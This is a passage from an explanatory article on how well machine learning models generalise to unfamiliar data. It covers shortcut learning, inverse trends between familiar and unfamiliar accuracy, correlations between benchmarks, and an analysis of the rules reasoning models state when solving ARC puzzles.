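This theory is too simple to cover the measured lines in general, since it yields a slope but no intercept. But it correctly predicted that noise would break the line unless the noise varied in the same directions, and in the same proportions, as the data. R² was only 0.44 when the researchers added uniform random noise to CIFAR-10 images, but rose to 0.93 when they shaped the noise to match the natural variation among the images.

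The theory also assumes that the direction of the shift is unrelated to the features the models rely on. A shift that affects a shortcut violates this assumption.

### Equal scores at home, very different scores at a new hospital

The clearest exception in the study was Camelyon17, a collection of microscope images of tissue from breast cancer patients. The task is to decide whether an image contains any tumour. The researchers trained models on images from some hospitals and tested them on images from another, which stained and scanned its samples differently. Among models with 95% accuracy on images from the familiar hospitals, accuracy on images from the new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95%.

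The spread remained when Miller and colleagues averaged each type of model over ten training runs, so chance variation between runs does not fully explain it. Training first on ImageNet did not narrow the spread either. Adding heavily altered copies of the images to the training data narrowed it but did not remove it.

The test itself may be part of the cause. Images from one slide resemble one another, so a large test set may contain far fewer independent cases than images. The researchers simulated this with CIFAR-10 by building test sets from altered copies of a few images, and accuracy on unfamiliar data varied much more.

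### How a reversed shortcut turns the line round

The shop's photograph rule shows how a shortcut can reverse the relationship between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data, not just weaken it. Suppose a model that follows the refund policy gets 85% of emails right in both countries, because some emails are hard to interpret. The rule "approve if there is a photograph" is right 95% of the time in Britain, but only 30% of the time abroad, where many fraudsters attach pictures they found online. Three models differ only in how often they use the photograph rule instead of the policy.

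| Model | Use of the photograph rule | Accuracy in Britain | Accuracy abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | Never | 85% | 85% |
| G | On half the emails | 90% | 57.5% |
| H | Always | 95% | 30% |

The best model at home is now the worst abroad. This reversal happens whenever the photograph rule is more accurate than the policy at home and less accurate abroad, so it would happen even if the rule were 80% accurate abroad. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* reaches a similar conclusion in its theory, that the strong positive line disappears when a non-causal correlation reverses, or weakens enough, on the unfamiliar data.

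But models that use the same shortcut can also show a perfectly regular upward trend. Suppose every model uses the photograph rule on half the emails and applies the policy to the other half, where accuracy ranges from 70% to 90% across models. Accuracy then runs from 82.5% to 92.5% in Britain and from 50% to 60% abroad. The models that do better in Britain also do better abroad, although every model loses 32.5 points there because of the shortcut. The trend therefore depends on how the models differ from one another as well as on the data.

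Real medical images have contained shortcuts of this kind. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes how researchers trained a model to recognise collapsed lungs. Many of the images with a collapsed lung also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube will do well on such data but miss patients who have not yet been treated.

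Models can rely on shortcuts even when the sound feature is enough by itself. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, tested this with a classifier that had to tell handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. The digit alone always determined the answer, but the researchers added a second feature, like a background colour, that correlated with the right answer in training and always matched the wrong one in the test. The stronger the correlation in training, the worse the classifier did in the test. In experiments on clinical data, *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) found that ordinary training produced worse-than-chance accuracy when the correlation behind an extreme shortcut of this kind reversed.

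### The search for inverse trends

Most large comparisons had found either that accuracy on unfamiliar data rises with accuracy on familiar data or that there is no clear trend, so some researchers concluded that real data rarely involve a trade-off between the two. Teney, Lin and colleagues argued in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2023) that earlier studies had included too narrow a selection of models.

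They returned to Camelyon17 with ten neural networks that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. They retrained only the last layer of each network, using ten random starts and one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 models. They also trained 24,000 models with a method that penalises models for relying on the same features as one another, so that the collection would include unusual solutions.

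In nearly all ten networks, longer training slightly raised accuracy at familiar hospitals and lowered it at the new one. The unusual models covered a wider range of scores, which made the decline obvious and revealed a rise before it. This suggests that accuracy on unfamiliar data peaks and then falls as the model adapts too closely to the familiar data. When the researchers plotted all ten networks together and kept only the ordinary models with ten passes of training, the decline was no longer visible, and the plot showed only the vertical spread of points that an earlier study had reported.

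They found inverse trends on four of five further datasets. The effect isn't limited to images, because in one of these datasets the task is to classify scientific abstracts by subject, with training and test abstracts from different periods. Another, Waterbirds, is weaker evidence about ordinary use, because its makers deliberately reversed the link between birds and backgrounds. Its score on unfamiliar data is also the accuracy on the worst of four groups, which can fall while average accuracy rises.

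Teney and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say how common inverse trends are. Many of their clearest examples come from models that no developer would have produced by accident. The ordinary Camelyon17 models varied so little in accuracy on familiar data that it could hardly have led a developer to a better or worse choice. Still, a developer who always keeps the version with the highest accuracy on familiar data may discard the one that would have worked best on unfamiliar data.

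Errors in the training labels can also produce an inverse trend. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) used satellite images in which Shi and colleagues had correlated the kind of object with the region of the world. They then gave images wrong labels with a probability of one half and trained more than 400 models. Among models that fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, those with higher accuracy on familiar data tended to have lower accuracy on unfamiliar data. The trend was positive for models trained on correct labels, and positive but weaker for models that were trained on the noisy labels and did not fit them all.

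A model can't reproduce a wrong label using the features that determine the right answer, so it learns irrelevant details instead. Relying on them does little harm while the data stay the same, but a shift can change them all. In a simpler simulation, Sanyal and colleagues found that more data made this worse. If clerks decided 5% of the shop's old refund requests wrongly, 50,000 emails would contain 2,500 mistakes to memorise, and 500,000 would contain 25,000. The satellite experiment used a far higher error rate, so it shows that the effect can occur, but not how large it would be in the shop.

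### Is a clean line a sign of a weak test?

If reversed shortcuts break the line relating familiar to unfamiliar accuracy, then a benchmark with a clean line may contain no reversed shortcuts. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derive conditions under which a shift reveals that a model relies on shortcuts, and show that the line disappears when those conditions hold. They find that most of the leading datasets for testing unfamiliar accuracy still show the line. Researchers have used these datasets to judge whether models resist shortcuts, but by this argument a model can score well on them while relying heavily on shortcuts.

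The satellite images fit the argument. *Spawrious* (2023) notes that the standard test set comes from later years and does not reverse the correlations in the training data. Miller and colleagues found an R² of 0.984 on this dataset. Shi and colleagues built a shortcut into images from the same dataset, and Sanyal and colleagues got an inverse trend on it after adding wrong labels.

Shortcuts can do harm even when the line slopes upward, as the example with constant use of the photograph rule showed. Miller and colleagues also found that models trained only on ImageNet lost less accuracy between CIFAR-10 and its newer reproduction than models trained on CIFAR-10 did. So part of the usual loss probably comes from patterns that CIFAR-10 training favours and that work less well on the new images, even though the scores of models trained on CIFAR-10 form an almost perfect line.

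A missing correlation can mislead too. Stanford HAI reports a recommendation that researchers prefer benchmarks where accuracy on familiar data is not linearly correlated with accuracy on unfamiliar data, but the correlation can also be missing because the test has too few independent cases. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) finds that tests built to catch shortcuts give conflicting results about which training method is best.

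Whether these benchmarks are "misspecified" depends on their purpose. Satellite images from later years are a poor test of whether a model resists shortcuts, but they are a good sample of what happens to satellite software over time. For that second purpose, the line relating accuracy on familiar data to accuracy on unfamiliar data is useful to know. A hospital whose data may contain chest tubes needs a test of resistance to shortcuts.

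An average can also hide a fall in accuracy on part of the unfamiliar test set. Suppose the shop replaces one model with another that does better in Britain, and tests both on 1,000 foreign emails. On 600 of them accuracy falls from 70% to 65%, and on the other 400 it rises from 60% to 80%. Overall accuracy rises from 66% to 71%, even though the new model is less accurate on the group that contains most of the emails.

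Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched widely used benchmarks for groups like the 600. They found subsets, sometimes containing more than half of the unfamiliar test set, in which higher accuracy on familiar data predicted lower accuracy on unfamiliar data. A search like this is likely to find a few such subsets by chance in any large test, but chance is a less likely explanation here because of the subsets' size and the recognisable content their examples shared.

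### Do language models follow a line?

The procedure used for image models starts by training every model on the same familiar data. Commercial language models don't meet that condition, because each developer uses its own training data.

The largest related study is Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*. They compared more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in its training. Instead of accuracy they used loss, which is higher the less probable a model finds the correct text. Let L_x be a model's loss on one dataset and L_y its loss on another. The points followed a regular curve:

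L_y ≈ K · (L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y.

E_x and E_y are the lowest losses that training on a given collection can reach on the two datasets. The researchers fitted K and κ to the data.

Changing the training data moved the curve a lot, and even removing duplicates from one collection shifted it slightly. Changing the model size, the training settings or the length of text a model could take in had little or no effect, as did replacing the usual language model design with a very different one called Mamba. Two models trained on the same data to the same loss should therefore do about equally well on other tests.

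This supports prediction, but it does not establish accuracy on the line, for two reasons. First, the researchers compared general web text with common benchmarks and had no matched pairs of familiar and unfamiliar datasets. Second, loss can be predictable even when accuracy is not. On the science questions of ARC-Challenge, a Mamba model's loss followed the curve closely, but its accuracy never rose above chance.

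The comparison between GSM8K and GSM1k fits this dependence on training data. Accuracy fell by different amounts for different developers' models, presumably because the developers had used different data. Predicting a model's GSM1k score therefore requires knowing who trained it as well as its GSM8K score.

Another difficulty is that a test meant to be unfamiliar may be familiar to a model trained on very broad data. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) examined CLIP, a type of model that learns from captioned web images and had seemed unusually good at generalising between photographs and drawings. The researchers sorted the training images and trained new copies on either photographs only or drawings and other renditions only. These copies generalised about as poorly as models trained on the much smaller ImageNet, which showed that much of the original's apparent robustness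 had come from training on both kinds of image.

A buyer can therefore trust comparisons between one developer's models more than comparisons between developers. When two models have trained on much the same data, the one that scores higher on familiar data will probably also do better on mildly different data. But if the shop compares models from two companies, each with its own secret training data, a two-point lead on a public benchmark is weak evidence that the higher-scoring model will handle the foreign emails better. None of these experiments included the leading commercial models of 2026, and outsiders can't repeat the procedure on those models without knowing which data count as familiar.

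## Does success on one unfamiliar test predict success on another?

Suppose the shop tries its refund model on emails from Ireland, which its training data did not include, and the model gets 90% right. The shop now plans to open in Canada and has no Canadian emails to test. For the Irish score to be evidence that the model handles unfamiliar emails in general, success in Ireland must predict success in Canada.

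Scores on two unfamiliar tests can rise together simply because some models are better than others. Models that are more accurate on familiar data are often more accurate on unfamiliar data too, so a model that does well on British emails will probably do better than most in both Ireland and Canada. The shop already knows the model's British score, so the Irish test helps predict how the model will do in Canada only if it adds information beyond that score.

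### Removing the effect of familiar accuracy

In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) studied this problem experimentally using natural language inference, a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "The kettle arrived with a cracked lid" implies "The kettle was damaged" and contradicts "The kettle arrived in perfect condition". The researchers left out pairs where the first sentence neither implies nor contradicts the second, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

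They fine-tuned models from two openly available families, OPT and OLMo2, on a small sample from either the SNLI dataset, which contains sentences based on image captions, or the MNLI dataset, which covers ten genres of speech and writing. During training they tested successive checkpoints on held-out items from the training dataset and on seven other datasets.

They then calculated partial correlations, which show whether two scores still move together after the effect of a third has been removed:

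1. For each unfamiliar test, fit a curve that predicts a checkpoint's score from its familiar accuracy.
2. Subtract the predicted score from the actual one. The remainder, called the residual, shows how much better or worse the checkpoint did than its familiar accuracy suggested.
3. Calculate the correlation between the residuals on one test and the residuals on the other.

The partial correlation is corr(e_A, e_B), where e_A and e_B are the residuals on tests A and B. An invented example with four checkpoints shows how far it can differ from the ordinary correlation. The best-fit lines are A = F − 10 and B = 0.8F − 6, where A and B are the test scores and F is familiar accuracy.

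| Checkpoint | Familiar accuracy | Test A | Predicted A | Residual A | Test B | Predicted B | Residual B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 62 | 60 | +2 | 49 | 50 | −1 |
| 2 | 75 | 63 | 65 | −2 | 55 | 54 | +1 |
| 3 | 80 | 68 | 70 | −2 | 59 | 58 | +1 |
| 4 | 85 | 77 | 75 | +2 | 61 | 62 | −1 |

The raw scores on A and B have a correlation of about +0.85, but the partial correlation, controlling for familiar accuracy, is −1. Whenever a checkpoint does better on A than its familiar accuracy predicts, it does worse than predicted on B. A developer who chose checkpoint 4 for its high score on A would also get the best score on B, but could have made the same choice from familiar accuracy alone. Between two checkpoints with equal familiar accuracy, the one with the higher score on A would do worse on B.

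### Seven tests without a common pattern

Boglioni and colleagues found no general pattern in the partial correlations. The same two tests could be positively correlated for one model and negatively for another, and a single model could have positive correlations between some pairs of tests and negative ones between others. The partial correlations did not become stronger in larger models or vary in any regular way with the training dataset. The researchers mainly used flexible curves in the first step, but straight lines gave similar results.

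The accuracies also varied widely. The table gives percent accuracy for the largest model in each family after training on 128 examples from SNLI, averaged over three training runs.

| Test | What it contains | OPT 30B | OLMo2 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (familiar) | Sentences based on image captions | 96.1 | 98.0 |
| MNLI | Ten genres of speech and writing | 86.0 | 84.1 |
| SciTail | Material from science exams | 76.8 | 60.7 |
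| RTE | General inference | 70.7 | 70.9 |
| HANS | Cases where three simple rules fail | 58.8 | 66.7 |
| ANLI | Items that people wrote to fool models | 53.0 | 65.4 |
| WNLI | What a pronoun refers to | 52.0 | 73.9 |
| PAWS | Sentences with nearly the same words | 49.7 | 69.6 |

MNLI and PAWS were both unfamiliar to these models. OPT 30B appeared to generalise well when tested on MNLI but did no better than guessing on PAWS, so a researcher who used only one of these tests could miss the difference. PAWS includes pairs such as "The shop sold Ann a kettle" and "Ann sold the shop a kettle", which use the same words but differ in meaning. A model that mostly checks whether two sentences share words could do well on many ordinary pairs and fail on these. The choice of test also affects which model looks better, since OPT leads OLMo2 by 16 points on SciTail but trails it by 20 on PAWS.

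The lack of a pattern in the partial correlations is weaker evidence than these accuracies. On WNLI, ANLI and PAWS, every OPT model trained on 128 examples scored within four points of 50%. If a model is guessing, its score varies mostly by chance, and no other test can predict that variation. Of the 21 pairs of unfamiliar tests, 15 include at least one of these three. Successive checkpoints are also similar, so a run provides fewer independent observations than it has checkpoints. Two scores that change slowly for unrelated reasons can therefore correlate strongly, either positively or negatively. Guessing is less of a problem for OLMo2 32B, which beat chance on all seven tests after training on SNLI, but the OLMo2 models showed no clear pattern either.

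The study covers one task, and its models learned that task from at most 128 examples. One of them, OLMo2 13B, reached only 61% accuracy on MNLI after learning from 128 MNLI examples. The largest models had about 30 billion parameters, and the researchers could not establish whether the test items were in the models' original training data. The results therefore can't show how scores on different unfamiliar tests relate to one another in the leading models of 2026, but they do show that a model can succeed on one unfamiliar test and fail completely on another test of the same task.

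### Which unfamiliar tests expose shortcuts?

Testers often use unfamiliar data to catch models that rely on shortcuts. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) examines whether such tests catch them. The researchers studied ten question-answering models, which answer a question by copying words from a passage. All ten were trained on the SQuAD dataset. Five were among the most downloaded models of this kind, and the researchers trained the other five themselves.

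They ranked the models by accuracy on five unfamiliar datasets and by how much each relied on five known shortcuts. One shortcut is to choose words near those that also appear in the question. Another is to choose the first item of the right type, such as the first person named in the passage when the question begins with "who".

To measure reliance on a shortcut, the researchers divided SQuAD's own test questions into those the shortcut would answer correctly and those it would not. If a model got 90% of the first group right and 81% of the second, its accuracy was a tenth lower on the second, so its reliance was 10%. This measure is imperfect because questions that defeat a shortcut may also be harder for other reasons.

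The table shows how well each accuracy ranking agreed with the ranking by average reliance on shortcuts, measured by Kendall's tau. Tau is about 0 when two rankings put half the pairs in the same order.

| Accuracy test | Agreement with the shortcut ranking |
|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 |
| NewsQA | 0.75 |
| SQuAD (familiar) | 0.70 |
| SearchQA | 0.25 |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 |

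A tau of 0.81 means that about 90% of pairs kept their order. For NaturalQuestions, the figure is about 55%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Using only NaturalQuestions would have taught a tester less about shortcuts than using the ordinary familiar test.

The differences at the top of the table are less secure. Ten models give only 45 pairs, and the gap between TriviaQA and SQuAD amounts to two or three of them. The published paper also gives two values for TriviaQA, 0.81 in its full set of correlations and 0.87 in a summary. The result also depends on how reliance is averaged. Štefánik and colleagues averaged each model's rank over the five shortcuts. Averaging the sizes of the accuracy drops instead, using their published scores, gives about 0.78 for TriviaQA, 0.76 for SQuAD and 0.11 for NaturalQuestions. The design may also favor the familiar test, because the researchers measured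 shortcut reliance and familiar accuracy on the same SQuAD questions.

A test can rank models well overall without identifying the best one. ELECTRA-Large relied least on shortcuts, with an average drop of 3.6%, but it came first on only one of the five unfamiliar tests, SearchQA, which ranked the ten models poorly overall. A different model came first on TriviaQA, by less than a tenth of a point. T5-Large, whose average drop was 4.7%, came first on both NewsQA and NaturalQuestions. Choosing T5-Large would do little harm if these five shortcuts were the only ones that mattered, but the researchers could measure only known shortcuts.

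### When two datasets share a shortcut

A test on unfamiliar inputs can miss a shortcut if the shortcut also works on those inputs. For example, the shop's photograph rule might fail in Canada but work in Ireland, where honest customers tend to attach photographs, as they do in Britain.

| Model | Britain (familiar) | Ireland (unfamiliar) | Canada (unfamiliar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the policy | 85% | 85% | 85% |
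| Approves photographs | 95% | 90% | 30% |

On the Irish emails, the photograph rule scores five points higher than the policy. The shop would take this as evidence that the model that approves photographs generalises better, and would choose the wrong model for Canada. Ten more tests from countries like Ireland would give similar results and lead the shop to the same mistake.

Štefánik and colleagues found signs that real datasets share shortcuts in this way. They trained separate copies of RoBERTa-Large on SQuAD and each of the five other datasets, then measured how far each copy relied on the shortcuts known from SQuAD. The average drop was 3.2% after training on SQuAD, 15.3% after TriviaQA, 16.2% after SearchQA and about 3% after each of the other three. Even where the average drop was small, the models relied significantly on several of the shortcuts.

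An earlier paper on the same task, *Think Twice* (2024), supports the same conclusion. Researchers had reported that certain training methods designed to reduce reliance on shortcuts improved accuracy on unfamiliar datasets. *Think Twice* finds that less use of shortcuts cannot explain those gains. A real gain in accuracy on unfamiliar data may therefore not be evidence that the model has stopped using the shortcut.

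A dataset that shares shortcuts can still be a useful test. RoBERTa-Large learned to rely heavily on shortcuts when trained on TriviaQA, yet ranking models by their accuracy on TriviaQA agreed best with ranking them by shortcut reliance, possibly because TriviaQA still contains enough questions on which the shortcuts fail. Štefánik and colleagues found no general explanation, but they noticed that the two poorest tests, SearchQA and NaturalQuestions, had unusual formats. SearchQA puts separators between pieces of text, and NaturalQuestions includes reference marks, so accuracy on these tests may depend largely on how well a model handles the format.

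### The evidence that good models are good at most things

The results so far come from small or older models that researchers had trained for one task. For general-purpose models, scores on one test predict scores on another much better. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The correlation was nearly as high between benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, as between those from the same category.

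Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found even closer agreement between benchmarks among newer models. The data came from a July 2026 snapshot of a public leaderboard whose operator runs every model with the same harness. Each configuration is a model at one setting, such as high reasoning effort. Across 96 configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks, the mean rank correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and every pair correlated positively. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks.

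Zhu also tried to predict scores on four of the twelve benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work or tasks that need several steps with tools. Zhu hid one of the four at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. A simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variance in the hidden scores, while release dates and model size explained only 46%. Scores on other tests therefore add information beyond a model's age and size.

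The 77% may be somewhat too high for a truly new test, because the eleven other benchmarks included the remaining three professional ones, and several configurations could belong to the same underlying model. Even so, two models' scores on old benchmarks are useful evidence of which will do better on a new one.

### Differences between models and differences within one

These correlations come from comparing models that differ in almost every respect. A model from 2026 usually has better training data, more computing power and more refined later training than one from 2023, and it does better on nearly everything. Scores on two benchmarks can therefore correlate strongly even if doing well on one has no direct connection to doing well on the other.

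Suppose one model from 2023 scores 40% on test A and 50% on test B, and another scores 50% on A and 40% on B. Of two models from 2026, one scores 80% on A and 90% on B, and the other scores 90% on A and 80% on B. The correlation between A and B is +0.88 across all four models, but −1 within each year. A buyer who chose between the two newest models by their scores on A would therefore pick the one that does worse on B.

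*The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) reports a real case of a correlation that exists only between groups. The study measured how confident a model was and how much its answers depended on its written reasoning, in several languages. The correlation between the two measures was −0.97 across language averages, but it averaged only −0.01 among individual items within a language. The groups in that study are languages, but a correlation between generations of models could likewise be absent within each generation.

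Release dates explain part of the agreement between benchmarks. Epoch AI warns that a wide range of release dates raises its correlations, because models built years apart will rank the same way on almost any benchmark. In Zhu's data, release date explained about half the variation in the main factor behind the scores. After the effect of date was removed, that factor accounted for 59.6% of the variation the benchmarks shared, down from 74.5%, although the sample was too small to rule out no reduction. Zhu also reports that a similar adjustment for model size in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) lowered the mean correlation between benchmarks from 0.64 to 0.48. These adjustments can remove too much, since newer and larger models may really have gained a general ability.

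Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, compared models from the same period instead. On four benchmarks, the mean correlation was 0.90 among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 0.73 among seven models from the following months, and 0.43 among four models from September 2024 onwards. A correlation based on four models is very rough, and Krakauer treats the results as provisional. Scores near the maximum could also explain the decline. Once every strong model gets nearly all of a benchmark right, the remaining differences are small and due more to chance, so correlations fall even if the models' abilities are as closely linked as before.

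### One ability, or many improved at once?

Even a correlation that survives these adjustments could have either of two explanations, which Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* calls "deep" and "contingent". In the deep explanation, a single ability underlies success at seemingly unrelated tasks, so raising it improves performance on all of them. In the contingent one, developers improve many separate abilities at the same time because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would rise together in both cases.

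High scores on other tests are a good reason to expect success on a task that no developer has worked on if the deep explanation is right, but a poor reason if the contingent one is, however strongly scores on existing benchmarks correlate. The contingent explanation would also fit Boglioni and colleagues' results, because none of their fine-tuning aimed to improve performance on all the tests at once.

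Epoch AI finds weak evidence for the contingent explanation. After the general factor, the next largest pattern in the scores separated models that were good at tasks with tools and computers from models that were good at vision and advanced mathematics. Several Claude models, which Anthropic had designed with a focus on coding with tools, were at the tools end. The pattern was only borderline significant. Epoch AI suggests that a better check would be an uncontaminated benchmark of something unusual for the models, though outsiders would find it hard to identify one.

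*The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025), which tests whether models can predict their own behaviour, comes close to this description. Scores on it correlated at 0.59 with a measure of general ability based on common benchmarks. That is lower than the typical figures for common benchmarks, as we would expect if the contingent explanation were right. But most models scored close to chance, which tends to weaken any correlation, so we can't tell from this result which of the two explanations is right.

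### A mixed result from prompted models

A study of newer models found that results on most unfamiliar tests agreed, with one clear exception. Iqbal, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multi-Dimensional Generalization of Large Language Models in Temporal Extraction Tasks*, asked six models to find either every expression of time in a text, such as "last week", or every event, such as "announced". They tested each model with seven kinds of prompt, making 42 combinations. The ordinary test used single sentences from the news. Other tests used altered words, whole documents, hospital notes, or a request to find times and events together.

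For expressions of time, combinations that ranked high on one test generally ranked high on the others. The same was true for events, except on the hospital notes, where rankings correlated negatively with those on the other tests. Models missed between 67% and 80% of the events in those notes. When Iqbal and colleagues looked only at prompts that included worked examples from the news, the hospital rankings agreed better with the rest, but still weakly.

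The researchers suspect that the large difference in vocabulary is the cause. Hospital annotators may also have counted different things as events, such as symptoms or blood tests. A model that learned the newspaper annotators' definition of an event especially well could then do worse on the notes. The 42 combinations also came from only six models, so the correlations partly reflect differences between prompts.

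As with familiar scores, the shop would learn only which model is likely to do best in Canada, even if the correlation were perfect. Three models could score 90%, 80% and 70% on the Irish emails and 52%, 51% and 50% on the Canadian ones. The shop could use the Irish scores to pick the best model for Canada, but that model would still decide nearly half the claims there wrongly.

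## Can a model solve new problems by a rule its testers did not intend?

A model can pass every unfamiliar test and still follow a rule that fails on the next new input. Its answers may not show this, because two different rules can give the same answers on every test. To find out which rule a model used, testers need problems whose rule they know but the model has never seen. A well-known set of puzzles comes close to meeting this requirement.

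### Puzzles that are meant to be new to everyone

François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019, in the work that separates what is new to a system from what is new to its developers. The corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, contains 1,000 puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, called demonstrations. In every pair, the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second, for instance by dropping each object to the bottom edge. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a test grid, and an answer counts only if every cell is right.

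Chollet wanted to measure how efficiently a solver learns a new skill, rather than how much it already knows. Each puzzle has its own rule, so remembering old answers helps little. The rules use ideas he considered close to innate in people, such as objects, counting and simple geometry, so a solver should gain little from having read the web. He also kept 200 of the puzzles private.

AI systems did poorly on the puzzles for years. In a 2024 contest, the best entry solved about 54% of a private set, short of the 85% target. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. People average about 64% on ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation puzzles, which are somewhat easier than the private ones.

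Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose faster. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that as recently as November 2025, the winning entry in a contest with tight limits on computing solved only 24% of the benchmark's private puzzles. A third version, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the still grids with interactive games. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it in September 2026, in the standard set-up reported in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

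A model can score well on ARC-AGI-1 without broad ability. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with only 75 million parameters, which the company designed to work only on grids and trained from scratch on ARC data. It solved about 76% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 but only about 17% of those in ARC-AGI-2. The leading models solve most of both sets, so they must be doing more than this one, but we can't tell what from their scores.

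### Marking the rule as well as the answer

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, asked models for the rule too. They used ConceptARC, a set of 160 simpler puzzles in the same format, built around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". Each puzzle has three test grids, which makes 480 tasks. They tested three reasoning models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.

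The models received each grid as a table of digits, one digit per colour, and replied with an output grid and a rule in words. The researchers then sorted the rules by hand into three classes. An intended rule captures the idea the puzzle's designers had in mind. An unintended rule fits all the demonstrations but uses some other pattern. An incorrect rule doesn't fit the demonstrations. The researchers compared the models' answers with people's answers from an earlier study, which showed the grids as coloured pictures.

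In one puzzle, the designers' rule was to remove the top and bottom objects, and Claude gave that rule. Gemini's rule was to sort the objects by size, break ties by colour number, and remove the first two. o3's was to remove every object of the smallest size. These invented grids show how such rules can give the same results at first and different results later.

| Grid | Top object | Middle object | Bottom object | Gemini's rule removes | o3's rule removes |
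|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration 1 | 2 cells, colour 3 | 6 cells, colour 1 | 2 cells, colour 5 | Top and bottom | Top and bottom |
| Demonstration 2 | 4 cells, colour 2 | 4 cells, colour 8 | 4 cells, colour 6 | Top and bottom | All three |
| Test | 5 cells, colour 4 | 3 cells, colour 1 | 5 cells, colour 7 | Top and middle | Middle |

Demonstration 2 rules out o3's rule. Gemini's rule fits both demonstrations but fails on the test grid, as it did in the real puzzle. It also depends on the arbitrary numbering of the colours. If the testers had swapped the digits for colours 2 and 8, the picture would look the same to a person, but Gemini's rule would no longer fit demonstration 2.

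An unintended rule can also give the right answer. In another puzzle, the solver had to name the colour in the middle of a row. Claude took the colours that appeared least often, sorted them by number and chose the second. This gives the correct answer, 4, for a row of colours 2, 4 and 9, but it would also give 4 for a row of 4, 2 and 9, where the middle colour is 2.

### How often did right answers come from the intended rule?

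On accuracy alone, o3 beat the people, 77.1% to 73.0%. The table shows each solver's accuracy and breaks down its correct answers by the kind of rule behind them, all in percent. "Tools" means the model could write and run short programs.

| Solver | Accuracy | Intended | Unintended | Incorrect | Unclassifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1 | 68.4 | 22.4 | 9.2 | 0.0 |
| o3 with tools | 75.6 | 72.7 | 20.9 | 6.3 | 0.0 |
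| Gemini 2.5 Pro with tools | 60.4 | 72.4 | 19.7 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with tools | 55.0 | 80.3 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 1.1 |
| People | 73.0 | 74.0 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 18.8 |

When o3 worked without tools, 32% of its right answers came with a rule that the designers had not intended or that didn't fit the demonstrations. For people the figure was 7%, but the researchers couldn't classify almost a fifth of the human rules. If all of those were unintended or incorrect, the human figure would be 26%, still below o3's but above Claude's.

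If we count only right answers that came with an intended rule, o3 solved 53% of the tasks without tools and 55% with them. People solved between 54% and 68%, depending on how many of the unclassifiable rules were intended. So o3's four-point lead disappears, although o3 and people score about the same at the low end of the human range.

The human comparison isn't quite fair to the models, because people were shown pictures while the models were given digits. People given tables of digits might also notice patterns in the numbers. Beger and colleagues accept that nobody has tested this. They dispute the inference that others drew from these scores, which came from the same tables of digits.

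A model may also not have used the rule it stated. The researchers checked whether each output grid followed from the rule given with it, and in the settings with tools it did in 92% to 98% of cases. That makes it unlikely that the rules were unrelated to the grids, but a model could still find a grid one way and state a different rule that gives the same grid.

The classification is also somewhat noisy. When four raters independently sorted 192 of the rules, pairs of them agreed on 85%. When the models attempted 48 of the tasks three times, each model's rule fell into the same class all three times on only about 55% of the tasks, though the overall share of rules in each class hardly changed. A model that produces an unintended rule on one attempt may therefore find the intended rule on the next.

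### Did the unintended rules cause mistakes?

The published percentages also cover o3's wrong answers, so we can work out how often each kind of rule led to the right grid. These are the counts for o3 without tools. The raters couldn't classify the rule for one further wrong answer.

| Kind of rule | Right grid | Wrong grid | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 253 | 9 | 97% |
| Unintended | 83 | 53 | 61% |
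| Incorrect | 34 | 47 | 42% |

The intended and unintended rules both fit every demonstration, so a tester who saw only the demonstrations could not have told them apart. On the next grid of the same puzzle, the intended rules were almost always right, while the unintended rules failed four times in ten.

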